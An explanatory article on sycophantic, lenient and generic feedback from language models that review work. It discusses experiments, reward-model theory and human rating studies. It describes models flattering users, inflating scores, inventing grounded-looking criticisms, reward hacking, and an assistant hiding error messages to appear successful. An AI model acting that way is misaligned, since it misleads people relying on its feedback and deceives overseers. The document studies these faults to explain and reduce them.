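# Sycophancy and over-agreeable feedback from language models that critique work

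## What over-agreeable feedback is and how models learn to give it

People now ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to criticise work such as essays, code, business ideas and scientific papers. Good criticism tells an author something true about the work that the author had missed or not faced. A model can fail at this by praising work that doesn't deserve it, or by making remarks so safe that they would fit any submission.

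Undeserved praise is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answer to what the user believes, wants or likes, at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. The term describes behaviour and does not imply that a model wants approval. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) quotes an early description by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who wrote in 2021 that sycophants will do whatever pleases you in the short term, regardless of later consequences.

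*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes three necessary conditions for sycophancy, so friendliness alone does not qualify. First, the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a claim to expertise. Second, the response shifts toward that cue. Third, the shift makes the response worse, for example by leaving an error uncorrected or a premise unexamined.

### Feedback sycophancy, leniency and generic comments

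Feedback sycophancy is a change in a model's assessment of a piece of work caused by cues about the user rather than by the work. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) measured it by asking five AI assistants to comment on maths solutions, arguments and poems, then asking again with an added remark that the user liked, disliked, had written or had not written the text. The text stayed the same, so a consistent shift had to come from the remark. The comments grew more positive when the user claimed to like the text and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it, so feedback sycophancy can also make a review too harsh. The measure is a little loose because another model, GPT-4, judged only whether the new comments were more positive than the old ones. Comments that kept every criticism but phrased it more gently might therefore count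 as well.

Leniency means giving work higher scores or more favorable verdicts than expert judges do, and models can show it without any cue about what the user wants to hear. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, had three models review 50 submissions to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. The prompts supplied reviewing guidelines and criteria but didn't hint at a preferred verdict. Human reviewers gave an average score of 4.3, while GPT-5 averaged 6.8 and the open models Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3 both averaged 7.9. Of the twelve models that *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) compared with human reviewers, most over-rated papers, but GPT-5.4 and its smaller version under-rated them.

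*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) reports that reviews written with a model's help were more lenient toward weak papers in general. Weak papers were also more often written with a model's help, so this leniency looked like favouritism toward model-assisted papers. The apparent favouritism disappeared once the analysis controlled for paper quality.

A generic comment is one that a reviewer could attach unchanged to many other works, such as a request for more datasets. People wrote such comments long before models did. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, note that authors at AI conferences complain of bare verdicts like "not novel", and that authors at a 2023 computational linguistics meeting flagged 12.9% of reviews as poor, mainly for vague criticism. As "not novel" shows, a comment can be both harsh and generic. A review can also list many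 complaints and still be lenient. In the study by Fichtl and colleagues, GPT-5's reviews raised a median of 36 concerns each, against 11 for human reviewers, but still came with higher scores.

### Five comments on one paper

Suppose a four-page paper presents a new program for recognising bird species from sound recordings. The authors compare it with an existing method, the baseline. Table 2 shows the new program naming the right species in 84% of test recordings and the baseline in 81%. Section 3 explains that the test recordings come from forests that supplied no training data, which is good practice. Section 4 mentions in passing that the authors tried forty combinations of training settings for their own program and kept the best one, but ran the baseline on its default settings. This unequal tuning is the paper's main flaw. Trying many settings can add a few points to almost any method,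 so the three-point lead may not come from the new idea at all.

Three properties of a comment matter here. A comment is valid if it is true of the work and identifies a real strength or flaw. It is grounded if it points to identifiable content, such as a section, a table or a claim. It has a constructive tone if its manner is professional and aimed at improvement, even if the comment is wrong.

| Comment | Validity | Grounding | Tone |
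|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery: "A superb paper. The results will transform the field." | Invalid: the main result is in doubt | None | Warm, but no help with revision |
| Generic criticism: "The evaluation is limited. Please add more datasets and more baselines." | Weak: true of nearly any paper, and it misses the flaw | None | Polite |
| Specific and valid: "The comparison is unfair. Section 4 gives the new program forty tuning runs and the baseline none, so Table 2 does not support the abstract." | Valid | Strong | Curt |
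| Specific but false: "Table 2 reports accuracy on forests used in training. Holding out some forests would fix this." | Invalid: Section 3 describes separate test forests | Strong in form | Constructive |
| Valid and kindly put: "Testing on unseen forests is a good choice. Section 4 tunes only the new program; tuning the baseline equally would show how much of the lead in Table 2 comes from the idea." | Valid | Strong | Constructive |

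The false comment about the forests is probably the most troublesome of the five, because apart from being false it looks like good feedback. It cites a table, names a specific problem and suggests a fix. Duan and Li (2026), in *TADDLE*, a system for detecting defective reviews, argue that models typically go wrong this way. A person who has not read the paper tends to write something short and evasive, while a model that has misread it produces long, orderly criticism built on invented details. Their example is a review that faults a paper for not extending to a type of problem that has its own section in the appendix.

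Scoring schemes can miss this. *EGTR-Review* (2026), for example, scores a review's "pertinency" from 1 to 10, with high marks for discussing concrete aspects of the paper and low marks for generic remarks. The forest comment would score well unless the judge also checked it against Section 3. Thakkar and colleagues' system for advising human reviewers checked separately for vague comments, misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks.

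The two comments about tuning make the same criticism, one curtly and one kindly. If a model switched from the curt version to the kind one on learning that the user had written the paper, the user would still get the same criticism, and Li and colleagues' test would not count the switch as sycophantic. If the model instead left out the tuning problem, that would be feedback sycophancy. If it reported the problem but gave the paper an 8 where experts gave a 4, the score would be lenient even though the comment was sound.

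There is some evidence that related faults are also separable inside models. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for patterns in models' internal activity that went with agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true claim, and praising the user. They could strengthen or weaken each behaviour with little effect on the others, so training that stops a model from endorsing errors may leave its flattery intact. Their experiments used sums and simple facts, with praise aimed at the person ("You are fantastic"). In critiques, praise is usually aimed at the work instead. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of what the user has produced.

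### What a peer review contains

Most of the evidence on these faults comes from scientific peer review, in which experts assess a paper before publication. In an ICLR review, the reviewer summarizes the paper, lists its strengths and weaknesses, and asks the authors questions. The reviewer also scores the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, rates it overall from 1 to 10, and states a level of confidence. ICLR asks reviewers to support their recommendation with arguments. It also asks them for feedback meant only to improve the paper, and to make clear that these points need not affect the decision. A review therefore has to both judge the work and help its author, and a model can do one well and the other badly.

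ICLR publishes its reviews, author responses and decisions on a website called OpenReview, including those for rejected papers. The 2025 conference drew 11,603 submissions, each with about four reviewers. Few other kinds of work come with several written expert opinions, numerical scores and a known outcome, all free to read. *Nature Communications* also publishes reviewer reports, but only for papers it accepted, so its archive contains no clear failures that a lenient model could over-rate.

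OpenReview does not keep the original PDF that reviewers read, so a model may be given a revised paper and look lenient because the authors have already fixed the problems the reviewers found. Fichtl and colleagues avoided this by collecting the submissions before revised versions appeared. Experts also disagree with one another. In a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, two independent committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of the papers, so a difference between a model's review and a single reviewer's is weak evidence that the model's review is wrong.

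### From imitation to reward

A model that reviews work starts as a base model, which has learned from a huge quantity of text to predict what comes next. A base model continues text and does not reliably answer requests. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows one completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006 with the right name, then continuing with unrelated fragments of web text.

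Developers first correct this by training the model to imitate good responses to requests, using the same next-word prediction as before. If the examples include reviews, the model learns their form and presumably their writers' habits, such as routinely asking for more datasets.

Imitation gives the model specific responses to copy but doesn't teach it which of two responses is better. To teach that, developers collect judges' choices between pairs of responses, called preference data. They use this data to train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model adapted to score any response. During reinforcement learning, the language model writes several responses to a request, the reward model scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. After many rounds, the language model produces responses that the reward model rates highly. This procedure is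 called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected responses.

What the model learns then depends on what the judges prefer. A paid rater with five minutes to compare two reviews of the bird paper cannot tell the valid criticism about tuning from the false one about forests without opening Section 3, since both look expert. The generic request for more datasets will never look wrong, and flattery is pleasant to read, especially if the rater wrote the paper. If raters even slightly prefer such comments, the reward model will learn that preference and reinforcement learning will amplify it in the language model. Formal models of reward make this intuition exact. The general name for this is reward hacking, which means gaining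 reward by exploiting a gap between what the scoring measures and what the developers want.

Commercial developers mix several sources of reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, among others, and says that how these are weighted shapes the model's behaviour. OpenAI published it after withdrawing an April 2025 update that had made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic.

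The judge can also be a large language model that scores or compares texts in a person's place, called an LLM judge. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an early large-scale example, has a model choose between two responses based on a written principle. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preferences are noisy but have little systematic bias, while a model's preferences are consistent but more systematically biased. A consistent bias is arguably worse for feedback, because training can reliably exploit it.

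Since about 2024, developers have also used rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for judging a response. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace a shift from single overall scores to explicit criteria that a judge can check one by one, including simple yes-or-no items. Often a language model writes a rubric for each request with a weight for each item, an LLM judge scores the response against it, and the scores become the reward.

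A rubric for reviews of the bird paper might include items on whether the review names a weakness, cites a section or table, proposes a remedy and stays courteous. It would catch the flattery, and the generic request would lose points for citing nothing, but the false comment about forests would pass every item. Catching that comment would require an item on accuracy and a judge that checks the paper. The rubric could include an item specifically rewarding the tuning criticism only if its writer already knew about the flaw.

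### Early measurements and the role of pretraining

Ethan Perez and colleagues published the first demonstrations of sycophancy in language models in 2022, in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. Each test question described a user and their opinion, for instance on politics or philosophy, and the researchers checked whether the model's answer matched that opinion. Large models tended to agree with the user. Sharma and colleagues later described these tests as proof-of-concept, and they were very different from realistic requests for feedback.

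According to Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Perez's team found sycophantic agreement already present in base models, and RLHF neither added to it nor removed it. That result is hard to reconcile with the explanation that models learn sycophancy from reward, but others have since reported base models with almost none. Yao and colleagues tried to resolve the disagreement by testing 13 versions of open models, saved at successive stages of training, on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Every base model shifted toward an answer that the prompt attributed to somebody, and shifted further for a professor than for an unreliable source. Base models largely did not give up an answer because the user objected ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right."), but every version with later training showed this behavior.

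So reward probably amplifies a tendency that models already learned from ordinary text, and adds new ones. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, found a similar pattern in personal decisions such as naming a cat. When the user announced a choice before asking about it, agreement rose in 105 of 106 models, by an average of 24 percentage points. In one open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the effect grew from 19 points to 42 at the DPO stage.

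In most of the large model families Parikh tested, the newest commercial models agree less when the user ends with a confident "right?" than when the user asks a neutral question. Nearly all of these models still agree more when the user ends with a hesitant "maybe?" than with "right?".

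## Theory: how training can favour pleasant and generic points

Reward training first fits a reward model and then trains the language model against it. Together, the standard formulas for these two steps show how a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the language model.

The first is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and ranks things from paired comparisons. It gives each response a score r, the reward. The chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

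P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Fitting a reward model means working backwards from recorded choices to the scores that best explain them. If raters choose a flattering review over a frank one 60% of the time, the flattering review gets a lead of about 0.4, the natural logarithm of 60/40.

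In the second step, developers limit how far the language model can go in pursuit of reward, since a model that drifts far enough may find nonsense that the reward model happens to score highly. They subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, usually the one that came out of the imitation stage. The penalty is a number β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The best trade-off between reward and penalty has an exact solution:

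new probability of a response ∝ starting probability × exp(r / β)

The symbol ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to one. A small β means a weak penalty, so training changes the model more. Suppose the model starts out equally likely to write either review. At β = 1, the flattering review's lead of 0.4 turns into odds of 1.5 to 1, and the model reproduces the raters' 60:40 split. At β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and the model writes the flattering review 98% of the time, even though raters preferred it only 60% of the time.

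Collecting more ratings doesn't fix this. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out that independent errors average out as the data grow, but a bias that pushes many judgments the same way remains. They suggest that the strain raters work under is a source of such bias. That is still a hypothesis, but the statistical point holds for any shared preference.

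### When raters' bias becomes the model's

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out exactly when reward training makes a model more sycophantic. They consider prompts in which the user reveals a false belief, and divide the possible responses into those that endorse the belief and those that don't. A model's sycophancy is its probability of endorsing, averaged over such prompts. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.)

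From the formula for the trained model they derive how much training changes the average of any measurable behaviour g:

change in g = Cov(g, exp(r / β)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the responses that the starting model would write, and Z is the average of exp(r / β) over those responses. A positive covariance means that the behaviour tends to come with high reward. So training increases sycophancy exactly when endorsing responses are over-represented among the starting model's high-reward responses.

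For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the result becomes

change in g = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the starting probability of the behaviour, m₁ is the average of exp(r / β) among responses that show it, and m₀ is the average among the rest. The factor p(1 − p) nearly vanishes when p is close to 0 or 1. A starting model that almost never endorses false beliefs therefore gives training little to amplify. When training pushes only weakly, the comparison of m₁ with m₀ reduces to a comparison of average rewards. Sycophancy then rises if endorsing responses earn more on average than correcting ones, which is the mean-gap condition.

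The derivation works for any behaviour, so g could equally record whether a review praises a weak paper or asks for more datasets.

Whether endorsing responses get a higher mean reward than correcting ones depends on the raters. Their preference can be measured as the log-odds that they choose the endorsing response over the correcting one, averaged over all such pairs. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, this average equals the gap in mean reward. Otherwise, the average guarantees a gap only if it exceeds a margin that grows with the misfit.

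Training may not favour endorsement even when endorsement wins most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten endorsing responses beat any correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Endorsement still wins 54% of comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning are about −0.09 because the rare heavy defeats outweigh the many narrow wins. Weak training would therefore push the model towards correction.

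Shapira and colleagues offer two reasons why raters might favour endorsement. A supportive answer may feel kinder, or the rater may share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters much, bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses. An author rating feedback on their own paper is a very clear example of this situation, though Shapira and colleagues leave the prediction as a conjecture.

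The proofs assume unlimited comparison data, a reward model that can represent any scores, and training that reaches the exact optimum. To see whether the gap occurs in practice, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or objects to the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with three open reward models. The endorsing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then had a language model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As the number of candidates grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where endorsing responses had scored higher on average and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts.

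These results are better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how large its effect is. On most prompts, the reward was higher for correction. The researchers also produced the two groups of responses by instructing a model to agree or to correct, so the groups may differ in warmth or hedging as well as in agreement, and those differences may have affected the reward. The questions also had known answers, while a critique of a paper usually has none.

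Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy, which is to subtract an agreement penalty λ from the reward of every response that endorses a false belief:

λ = max(0, β ln(m₁ / m₀))

This method changes the trained model less, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, than any other way to stop training from increasing sycophancy. It keeps sycophancy at the starting model's level but doesn't reduce it further. It also requires a reliable way to detect endorsement, and developers must know which beliefs are false. The second requirement is a problem for feedback on work, because the purpose of the review is to find out whether the work deserves praise.

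### Why generic points are safe

A rater has to open the bird paper to see that the comment about its test forests is false, whereas a request for more datasets contains no factual error to find. How raters treat claims they haven't checked therefore matters a great deal.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study raters who see only part of what they judge. In their simplest example, an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. If the user takes the absence of error messages as a sign of success, the assistant learns to hide them. In general, training in this setting maximises how good the behaviour looks given what the rater believes. If the resulting behaviour is not truly optimal, the model must be making itself look better than it is, giving up some real performance to make a good impression, or both. This gives a reason to expect that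 raters of reviews will overvalue false criticisms that look expert and undervalue true ones that they cannot confirm.

Raters often have little time to check anything, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists time pressure among the conditions that lead them to rely on superficial features.

The following illustration uses invented numbers to show how the amount of checking could affect what a model learns. A generic point always earns a reward of 0.3, because it impresses nobody and nobody can catch it out. A specific criticism is valid 70% of the time. It earns +1 if the rater checks it and finds it valid, −1 if the rater checks it and finds it false, and −0.2 if the rater doesn't check, on the assumption that an unconfirmed objection is slightly unwelcome. If raters check a share c of specific criticisms, the average reward is

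c × (0.7 − 0.3) − 0.2 × (1 − c) = 0.6c − 0.2

When raters check 30% of specific criticism, it scores −0.02 on average, which is 0.32 below the generic point. It scores higher than the generic point only if raters check more than five sixths of it. The table shows how often the trained model would make the generic point if the starting model made both kinds of point equally often.

| Specific criticisms that raters check | Average reward of a specific criticism | Generic share at β = 1 | Generic share at β = 0.1 |
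|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.20 | 62% | 99% |
| 30% | −0.02 | 58% | 96% |
| 50% | 0.10 | 55% | 88% |
| Five sixths | 0.30 | 50% | 50% |
| All | 0.40 | 48% | 27% |

With 30% checking, then, most of the criticisms in this example are true and the model still learns to avoid making them.

The table assumes that the reward model cannot tell valid criticisms from false ones, so every specific criticism receives the average reward for its kind. If the reward model could tell them apart, a valid criticism would earn 1.2c − 0.2, which is more than the generic point earns once raters check over about 42% of criticisms. With half of them checked and β = 0.1, the generic share would be 34% instead of 88%. Such a reward model can therefore make up for a good deal of the checking that raters skip, but when they check 30% of criticisms, a valid one earns 0.16 and the generic point still earns more.

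The −0.2 is the assumption most open to doubt. Raters may well like an unchecked criticism that cites a table and sounds expert. If it earned +0.5 instead, specific criticism would average 0.47 with 30% of criticisms checked, easily beating the generic point. But if nobody checked, true and false criticisms would earn the same, and training would not favour the true ones. Too little checking can produce bland reviews or confidently wrong ones, depending on how raters feel about claims they can't confirm.

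There is another route to generic feedback that doesn't depend on the fear of being caught. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. They model the reward as true quality plus α times the logarithm of the response's starting probability, so that α measures the taste for typical text. Putting this into the formula for the trained model gives

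new probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

Any positive α makes responses that were already likely even more likely. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from 6,874 pairs of responses in a public preference dataset, where raters had judged both responses in each pair equally correct. The estimates were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. With α = 0.57 and β = 1, a response that started out twice as likely as an equally good one ends up about three times as likely, or about a hundred times as likely if β = 0.1. These multiples are rough, because the estimates come from average probabilities per word fragment and the formula applies to whole responses.

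A request for more datasets is probably among the most likely comments from a model on any machine-learning paper, while a complaint about unequal tuning in Section 4 fits only a few papers. If so, the preference for typical text directly favours generic comments. More checking might not remove this preference, since it appeared even when raters had judged the responses equally correct.

The trained model need not be blander than people, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models, on some datasets, produce more varied output than the human writing they should match. Training that narrows such a model's output could bring its variety closer to that of human reviewers.

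### How fixing one bias can feed another

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines five features as sources of error in reward models, including flattery and vagueness. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows why penalising a problematic feature can fail. Surface features such as length, confidence and agreeableness correlate with one another and with quality, so when developers remove the reward for one, training can push the model towards another.

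The main experiment trained a small Llama model with a penalty on response length. The average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (word fragments), as intended, but the model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused both shifts. This is plausibly because hedging makes responses longer, and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher.

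The length penalty did not significantly change sycophancy in that experiment, but such a penalty could still favour responses that take the asker's side. Across 14,375 responses from eight models to people asking whether they had behaved badly, those that took the asker's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after the researchers controlled for the model and the question.

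The agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived also targets a single feature. To extend the earlier illustration, suppose a starting model flatters, makes generic criticisms and makes specific criticisms equally often, and that these responses earn rewards of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.02 respectively. At β = 0.1, training without a penalty produces 88% flattery, 12% generic criticism and 0.5% specific criticism. A penalty just large enough to bring flattery back to a third does not change the other two rewards, so generic criticism makes up 64% of responses and specific criticism under 3%. The penalty would look successful if judged by flattery alone, but the author would still learn very little from the feedback.

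Developers can easily miss such a shift. They usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses, but the language model trained with it writes different ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on the fixed set can distinguish a real fix from a bias that has moved to another feature, even if the score is computed with perfect knowledge of quality. Developers can tell the two apart by measuring what the trained models write, provided they also track the other features. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough to show that its correction had succeeded.

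### Rubrics that reward what a response contains

How much room a rubric leaves for pleasant filler depends largely on what its criteria reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, classified 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the total weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature. Only 8.6% of the weight was for items that checked that claims were correct or that something undesirable was absent. Rubric writers can list what a good answer should include, but not every way an answer might mislead or ramble.

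Under such a rubric, an extra sentence may satisfy another item and will rarely lower the score, so longer responses tend to score higher. A medical model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained this way became more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Judges using the rubric preferred it to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric, the same judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence that the rubric's imbalance caused the decline is correlational.

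*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up item scores. Each item adds a fixed number of points, however hard it is to satisfy. A correct decision to send a patient to hospital may add no more than a reminder to drink water, which is much easier to produce. The paper's experiments on medical answers suggest that length is only part of the problem. Shortening the trained model's answers by 42% did not make them more appropriate by doctors' criteria. Grouping the same items, so that an answer scored points for a group only if it satisfied every item in it, recovered about a third of what training had lost.

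If the bird paper's four-item rubric gained a fifth item, on accuracy, the false comment about test forests would still score four out of five with equal weights. It would score zero if credit required satisfying all five items together. Grouping also changes which skills are worth learning, because satisfying one item raises the expected score only in proportion to the chance that the model satisfies the others in its group. A model that can't yet make accurate criticisms would gain little from learning to cite tables.

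The same paper tested the incentives before training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical cases and rescoring them. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the additive reward by 7.3 points. Naming only the general topic lowered it by 0.4, and deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. This suggests that vagueness doesn't always raise the reward. In that setting, the easy way to gain reward was to mention specific things without saying anything useful about them, which is closer to the false comment about forests than to the request for more datasets.

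### Where the theory could fail

Careful checking is the clearest remedy, and some evidence suggests it works. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained their medical model against a weak LLM judge, three stronger judges unanimously rejected a growing share of the newly credited rubric items, rising from 39% to 65% during training. With a better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

Raters could also discount what they can't see. In the model that Lang and colleagues use, the distortion disappears if the rater reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the assistant behaves. No real rater meets those conditions, but one who had often caught an assistant inventing details might stop giving it credit for a table reference they haven't checked.

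A few outstanding responses can also reverse the prediction, because the mean-gap condition applies when training pushes weakly, while the highest rewards dominate under strong pressure. In the illustration with 30% checking, suppose one specific criticism in twenty is so obviously right that the reward model gives it +1, and the others score slightly lower so that the average stays at −0.02. The generic share is still 57% at β = 1, but it falls to 2% at β = 0.1 because the model learns to produce criticisms like the outstanding ones. Shapira and colleagues prove the same kind of reversal in general terms. It requires that the starting model sometimes writes such criticisms and that the reward model scores them highly. If the reward model gives top scores to impressive-looking mistakes, strong training will favour those instead.

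Even accurate checking misses flaws that the scoring leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the better judge cut the medical model's loss of overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points on a seven-point scale. Quality still fell even though that judge agreed with the stronger ones on about 92% of rubric items.

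## Experiments on what people reward in feedback

Reward training amplifies whatever raters prefer, so a model's feedback depends heavily on what people reward when they judge feedback. The largest body of evidence comes from *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023), a study of the 2022 NeurIPS conference. The researchers invited conference participants to rate the reviews that papers had received, and 7,740 of them completed 24,638 evaluations. They included 3,429 authors, who rated the reviews of their own papers; 2,395 reviewers, who rated other people's reviews of a paper they had also reviewed; 493 meta-reviewers, who each oversee the reviewing of many papers; and 1,423 outsiders with relevant expertise who hadn't handled the paper.

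Each evaluator received the paper and the review, and scored the review's overall quality from 1 to 7. They also rated, on five-point scales, whether the review showed an understanding of the paper, covered everything a review should, supported its judgments and gave constructive feedback. The questionnaire's example of a review with the lowest overall score was a generic one that would fit any paper. For a high mark on support, a review's objective arguments had to be correct and grounded in the paper.

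### Padding a review

To test whether length alone raises scores, Goldberg and colleagues took ten reviews of ten papers and wrote a longer version of each that added no information. They repeated the summary in other sections, copied in parts of the paper's abstract, turned headings into introductory sentences and wrote out the answers to the review form's multiple-choice questions. The average review grew from 268 words to 755. Each of 458 outsiders then rated one review, in either its original or longer version, chosen at random. The raters didn't know the experiment was about length.

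The original reviews scored 3.73 on average and the padded ones 4.29. To express the effect in a way that doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between scores, the researchers formed every possible pair of one padded and one original evaluation of the same review, then calculated

τ = (pairs in which the padded version scored higher + half of the ties) / all pairs

τ was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.69), whereas it would be 0.5 if length had no effect. Meta-reviewers, who judge reviews as part of their job, scored padded reviews 0.39 points higher, and ordinary reviewers scored them 0.58 points higher.

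The rating for coverage rose most, by 0.83 points on its five-point scale, perhaps because a longer text looks as if it covers more. Ratings for supporting evidence and constructiveness also rose, by 0.31 and 0.37 points, although the padding contained neither evidence nor advice.

Each evaluator saw only one version. Someone comparing the two side by side, as raters of training data usually do, would probably notice the filler, but might still prefer a padded review to a different, shorter one. The padded version kept all the original criticisms, so the trial did not test how evaluators would treat a review that replaced them with generic ones, such as requests for more datasets.

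### Authors and the verdict on their own papers

Authors responded much more strongly to a favourable verdict than outsiders did to padding. Goldberg and colleagues couldn't assign verdicts at random, so they looked for pairs of otherwise similar reviews of the same paper, both rated by the same author. One review recommended at least a weak accept and the other a weak reject or worse. The longer review was at most one and a half times the length of the shorter. At least two non-authors had also rated each review, and their average scores for the two reviews differed by at most one point.

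These rules left 418 pairs. Authors scored the accepting review 1.41 points higher on average. The statistic τ, now the share of pairs in which the author scored the accepting review higher (again counting half of the ties), was 0.82.

| Rating | Padded minus original, rated by outsiders | τ | Accepting minus rejecting, rated by authors | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (7-point scale) | 0.56 | 0.64 | 1.41 | 0.82 |
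| Understanding (5-point) | 0.25 | 0.57 | 1.12 | 0.78 |
| Coverage (5-point) | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Supporting evidence (5-point) | 0.31 | 0.59 | 1.28 | 0.80 |
| Constructiveness (5-point) | 0.37 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0.77 |

Authors know their papers better than anyone, so they may spot mistakes in a hostile review that outsiders miss. That could explain part of the gap in the ratings for understanding and evidence. It doesn't easily explain the gap in the coverage rating, which measured only whether the review commented on the paper's soundness, presentation, contribution, strengths and weaknesses. Anyone can check that by reading the review, yet authors rated the accepting one almost a full point higher. A welcome verdict seems to have improved their opinion of the rest of the review.

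The matching is imperfect, because two outside ratings measure quality only roughly and real differences of up to a point could remain. In the wider data, however, authors clearly rated reviews higher when the verdict was more favorable, while non-authors' ratings showed no strong relationship with the verdict.

This fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that bias will be worst when the person who asks for a response also rates it. Sharma and colleagues also found that human preference data can favour responses that agree with the user. The formula that turned a 60:40 preference into odds of 58 to 1 at β = 0.1 would turn an 82% preference into odds of nearly four million to one. This is an extreme case, because no developer trains only on authors' verdicts about their own papers. The bias is also a reason to be cautious about surveys in which authors rate AI feedback on their own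 work.

### How much of a rating reflects quality

Evaluators often disagreed with one another. Goldberg and colleagues compared pairs of evaluators who had rated the same two reviews. After discarding ties, they found that the two people ranked the reviews in opposite orders 28–32% of the time, depending on the rating. Random scoring would give 50%. Reviewers of papers at the 2016 conference had disagreed in 25–30% of such comparisons, so people seem to find it about as hard to agree on a review as on a paper.

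The researchers also fitted a model in which each score is the sum of the review's quality, the evaluator's usual generosity and a remainder specific to that evaluation. The remainder's variance was about one and a half times that of quality. Their estimates imply that quality accounted for only about a third of the variation in scores, compared with about 45% in an earlier analysis that applied the same kind of model to paper reviews from 2014. Generosity also varied more among authors than within the other groups.

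The model's estimate of the standard deviation of review quality is about 0.76 points, so adding filler raised a review's score as much as improving its quality by roughly three quarters of a standard deviation.

All the evaluators had volunteered and knew they were in an experiment, and their ratings had no consequences. People might take more care if a rating could keep a reviewer from winning an award, but they might also become more biased or dishonest if they had something to gain. In this study, authors favoured kind reviewers even though they could gain nothing by it.

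### When a model takes the user's side

Goldberg and colleagues' evaluators judged reviews of research papers. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond when a model approves or disapproves of their own behaviour. They first measured how often 11 models endorse what users describe doing, and reported that the models did so 49% more often than humans.

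The figure is in percentage points, although the wording suggests a relative increase. For 3,027 requests for personal advice, the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from a human baseline of 39%, and the average difference is 48 points. An earlier preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), gives the underlying rates. Human advisers endorsed the user's actions in 39.1% of cases and the models in 77.2% to 94.3%, averaging about 87%. The models therefore endorsed users more than twice as often as humans did.

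The overall figure of 49 appears to be the average of this 48 and the figures for two other datasets, 51 and 47. One of these datasets consisted of posts to a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer at fault, so the human rate was zero by construction. The other contained statements about harmful actions, and the preprint lists no human rate for it.

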